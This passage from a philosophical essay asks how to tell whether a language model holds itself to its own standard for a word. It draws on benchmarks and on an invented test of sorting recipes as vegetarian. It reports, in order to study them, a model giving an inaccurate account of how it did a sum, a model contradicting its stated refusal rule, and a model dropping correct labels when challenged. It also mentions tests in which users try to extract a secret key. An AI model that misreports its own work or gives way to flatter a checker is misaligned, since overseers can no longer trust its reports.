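5. Something must be able to show that the checker is wrong. Her verdict is one more use of the word, and it can be mistaken like any other.

### Rules that the tester supplies

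Benchmarks for rule-following usually meet the requirement that the standard be fixed in advance, because the testers write the rules. In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built 14 short scenarios. In one, a model must not reveal a secret key. A user tries to make it break the rule, and a program searches the replies for the key. Most models of the time failed a significant share of these tests, though GPT-4 scored almost perfectly.

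Even a perfect score would show only that a model does what the testers told it to do. When Mu and colleagues gave the rules in a user's message, they also wrote the model's reply accepting them: "I understand and will comply with the rules." But on Verheggen's view, the commitment that helps give a word its meaning must be the speaker's own.

Barman and colleagues see part of this problem. They point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Yet their tests also compare a model's answers with results the testers fixed beforehand.

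The false rules that Sun and colleagues gave to models provide better evidence about which standard a model is using, because they conflict with what the model has learned. The effect was much larger in a content-moderation task than on the puzzles about family relations. GPT-4o gave the answer the rule required 99.7% of the time when the rule was true, but only 8.2% of the time when the researchers had replaced the rule's conclusion with a randomly chosen wrong answer.

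As a test of obedience, 8.2% is a terrible score. But a speaker who already has a standard for "harmful" should not abandon it because someone hands her a false rule. GPT-4o's refusal to follow the rule is therefore some evidence that its answers depend on a standard it acquired earlier. (If the prompt had clearly asked it to pretend that the rule was true, this would be weaker evidence.)

Another way to find out what standard a model uses is to ask it. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models when they would refuse requests in 45 categories of potentially harmful material. A further model call classified the rules in their answers, for instance as absolute or as allowing exceptions. Mittal then sent the models test requests in new conversations that didn't mention these rules, and compared their behaviour with the stated rules. On a scale where 1 means that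 a model's behaviour always matched its stated rules, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.25 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80, although o4-mini's answers contained no testable rule for 13 of the categories.

This is closer to a normative check, because the rules come from the models and the tester sets them down before looking at what the models do. But a conflict between a stated rule and behaviour doesn't show which of them is mistaken. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it complied with them. It may have broken its own rule or, equally, described itself wrongly, as Claude did when it described a method of adding that it had not used.

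A model's definition is therefore only a candidate for the standard. In their experiments on defining and applying concepts, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried crediting a model with understanding only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept. This made its later success only modestly easier to predict. A checker should write down the model's definition and any rival standards in advance, and then look for cases where they lead to different classifications.

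Researchers can apply the same principle to the parts of a model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a pattern of activity that Anthropic's researchers studied in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, but it might have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general. So the researchers also checked whether other things produced it, and found that it reached its greatest strength only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

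### A slip, a misuse or another meaning?

Researchers usually report accuracy, which doesn't distinguish slips from consistent use of a different rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gives models' accuracy on puzzles grouped by the concept they involve. Google's Gemma4-31B scored 80% on puzzles about centres but only 44% on puzzles about sameness and difference. The lower score doesn't show whether the model slipped more often on those puzzles or consistently looked for the wrong kind of sameness.

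Repeating a question will expose many slips. Looking for a pattern in the errors that remain can then help to identify a stable misuse. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. (The middle line should have seven.)

To find out whether two people mean different things by a word, we can stop them from using it and see whether they still disagree when they describe the case in other terms. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the method of elimination in *Verbal Disputes*. People who agree about what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one, but people who agree about what "killed" means can still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

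Eliminating a disputed term works only if the parties understand the remaining terms alike. Daniel Cohnitz describes a test that asks whether a dispute persists after the parties have made every possible terminological distinction. Nobody can go through every possible distinction, and each new one uses words that somebody might understand differently, as Wittgenstein's pupil might with "the next number but one". Elimination can move a disagreement to words that cause less trouble in practice, but it won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic.

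Models sometimes have the relevant information and don't use it, which further complicates the check. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of questions about recognising a character's mental state, but only 27.5% of those that required applying such knowledge. Changing the prompts and examples closed part of the gap. A model may likewise be able to list what is in a sauce but not use that information when labelling the recipe. The checker therefore has to show the model the fact and the label together before she concludes that it means something different by the label.

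### Two hundred recipes

In an invented example, a model defines a vegetarian recipe as one that contains no meat or fish. It then sorts 200 recipes, and 12 of its labels conflict with its definition or with how experts use "vegetarian". It would score 94% on a simple agreement check.

Before looking at the labels, the checker wrote down two possible standards. One is the model's own definition. The other is the experts' rule, which also excludes anything else from the body of a slaughtered animal. The two give the same result for most recipes but differ on cheese made with animal rennet, a substance from calves' stomachs that makes milk curdle.

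When the checker repeats the test several times, the model usually labels four of the 12 mislabelled recipes correctly, so she concludes that those four errors were slips. She needs to repeat all 200 recipes, because repeating only the 12 would show her wrong labels becoming right but never right ones becoming wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their own tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of a test's runs gave its most common result. At that rate, about 15 of the 200 labels would differ from the model's usual ones on any single run, so four slips would not be surprising.

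The model repeatedly calls five recipes vegetarian although they include a sauce made with anchovies. If the checker asks whether the sauce contains fish, without using the word "vegetarian", the model's answer is no. So the disagreement is about what the sauce contains. When the checker points out the anchovies, the model withdraws all five labels. The labels conflicted with both the model's own definition of "vegetarian" and the experts' rule, because anchovies are fish.

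The model labels three recipes vegetarian, although it correctly identifies the rennet in their cheese as coming from calves' stomachs. When the checker reminds it of this, it keeps the label and replies that the cheese contains no meat or fish. Its disagreement with the experts is therefore over the word "vegetarian", not the facts about the cheese. Many people who call themselves vegetarians use the word as the model does, since they eat Parmesan, which is traditionally made with animal rennet.

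So far, the five withdrawn labels look like the best evidence that the model holds itself to its definition. As a control, the checker then picks 20 correct labels and tells the model that each is wrong, without giving a reason, and the model withdraws nine of them.

A model that gave way to 45% of all challenges, whatever the challenger said, would withdraw about two of the five labels on average. The probability that it would withdraw all five is

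$$0.45^5 \approx 0.018$$

so the mention of anchovies probably made some difference. But 20 challenges are too few to measure the rate precisely. If the model really gives way 65% of the time, the probability rises to about 0.12. The calculation also treats the five withdrawals as independent, and if all the recipes use the same sauce, the model may in effect have made one decision five times.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the checker gave a reason when she challenged the five wrong labels but none when she challenged the 20 correct ones. A model that accepts almost any objection naming an ingredient, true or false, would also have withdrawn all five wrong labels. Mancoridis and Hitzig's results can't fill this gap, because nobody in their experiments challenged the models' verdicts.

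To test it, the checker could falsely claim that some sauces contain anchovies while the model can see the list of ingredients. If the model withdraws those labels too, its earlier withdrawals are very little evidence that it was responding to fish. If it points to the list and keeps the labels, the earlier withdrawals are much better evidence.

The control weakens the evidence that the model can recognise mistakes in its labels and hold itself to its definition. It doesn't show that the five original labels were correct. If the definition is the model's standard, they were mistakes before anybody said so, because the sauce contained fish.

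It also affects how we should interpret the rennet labels. A model that gives way 45% of the time would still defend its labels on three recipes in a row with a probability of about 0.17, so the model's defence of these labels may not reflect a settled view. The checker would need to try more recipes, perhaps with gelatine, to be confident that the model uses "vegetarian" in a different sense from the experts.

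### Who checks the checker?

Experts also make mistakes. If they mislabel 1% of recipes, about two of the 200 labels that the checker treats as correct will be wrong, which matters a lot when there are only 12 conflicts to explain.

The problem remains when a program does the checking instead of people. Mu and colleagues used exact matching to detect whether a model had revealed a secret. If the password is "Open Sesame" and the model writes "open sesame", the model passes. The program did what its code required, but anyone who wanted to keep the password secret would say the model had failed.

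Using another model as a judge introduces different errors. Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and describes it as external to the four models under evaluation, but it is one of the four. In the study by Allen and Groth, GPT-4o likewise judged its own explanations as well as those of other models. If a model misuses a term in an answer, it may well make the same mistake when it judges that answer, so a favourable judgment would be little evidence that the term was used correctly.

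Allen and Groth propose having several people label the same cases and measuring how often they agree. This would help catch individual slips. But if each checker needs another checker's approval, the checking never ends, and if we stop when everyone agrees, we are still only checking for agreement.

We can settle whether the sauce contains anchovies by checking the jar. The checker, the experts and the model can all consult the list of ingredients, and if someone doubts the list, a laboratory can test the sauce. Their answers don't determine whether the sauce contains fish, so the checker can be wrong about it, and the model might correct her.

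Nobody disagrees about what the cheese contains, so examining it can't settle the dispute about rennet. The experts can explain why their rule is useful, for instance to people who avoid any product of slaughter, and they can show that food labels follow it. But to say that the *model* has made a mistake, they need to explain why its use of the word should be judged by their rule and not by the model's own definition or ordinary usage.

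### Whose mistake is it?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* is one of the few works that apply philosophical criteria of this kind to the inner workings of models. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look for states that a model uses to produce its answers, not just states that accompany certain topics. When Anthropic's researchers forced the Golden Gate Bridge pattern to ten times its normal maximum, Claude responded that it was the bridge, so the pattern clearly influenced the model's output.

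Beckmann and Queloz add that a concept must allow for a difference between correct and incorrect applications, and that this difference must not depend only on what seems right to whoever applies the concept. They describe two accounts of where this difference could come from. On the first, it is enough that other people assess the applications. On the second, a state must have acquired the function of representing something, as in the theories of Millikan and of Mollo and Millière. Beckmann and Queloz think language models plausibly satisfy both accounts.

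People's assessment of a machine's output is not enough to show that the machine has its own standard of correctness. An adding machine is assessed whenever its owner complains about a total, and the program that copies recipe labels can be assessed in the same way. Such assessment gives the machine at most a standard that belongs to other people. A function acquired in training could give the model a standard of its own, but the checker would then have to find out what training actually rewarded.

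Different accounts of the standard also lead to different verdicts on the 12 recipes:

| View | Four labels that vanish on repetition | Five that overlook anchovies | Three that accept animal rennet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Mistakes, by the community's standard | Mistakes, by the community's standard | Mistakes if the community follows the experts; otherwise correct |
| Davidsonian | Mistakes by the model's own standard if it has the necessary history with other speakers; otherwise only departures from ours | The same | With that history, correct if the model means something different by the word; without it, incorrect only by our standard |
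| Dispositional | Mistakes, by the model's own standard | Correct on the simplest version; mistakes by its own standard if its tendency to correct itself counts | Correct, by the model's own standard |
| Function-based | Mistakes by the model's own standard if training gave it the function of tracking ingredients | The same | Depends on whether training rewarded the experts' rule or a looser one |

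The checker can treat the slips as errors on all four views, but the views require different evidence about whose errors they are. A dispositionalist can rely on repeated tests. A defender of Davidson would ask whether the model had ever settled a disagreement with somebody about things they could both examine, and whether doing so had helped to fix what its words mean. On the function-based view, the training data matter more than anything the model says during the test. If the people who rated its answers had also overlooked the anchovies, training might have given it the function of matching their labels instead of tracking ingredients.

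On Kripke's version of the community view, the standard would be the community's rather than the model's own, as it is for a person. The checker could look at how cooks, food manufacturers and vegetarians use the word, but she might find that they disagree about rennet. She would then have to say which group's use the model should be judged by.

When the model withdrew the nine correct labels, it replaced them with wrong ones by its own definition, because those recipes still contain no meat or fish. A dispositionalist has to explain why the model's first answer should count for more than its tendency to give way, without simply assuming that the first answer was right. On the function-based view, the part of the model that gives way may have done exactly what training rewarded, if raters preferred answers that agreed with them. The model would then have succeeded at pleasing the checker,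 but if another part of it has the function of tracking ingredients, the model would also have failed by its own standard for "vegetarian".
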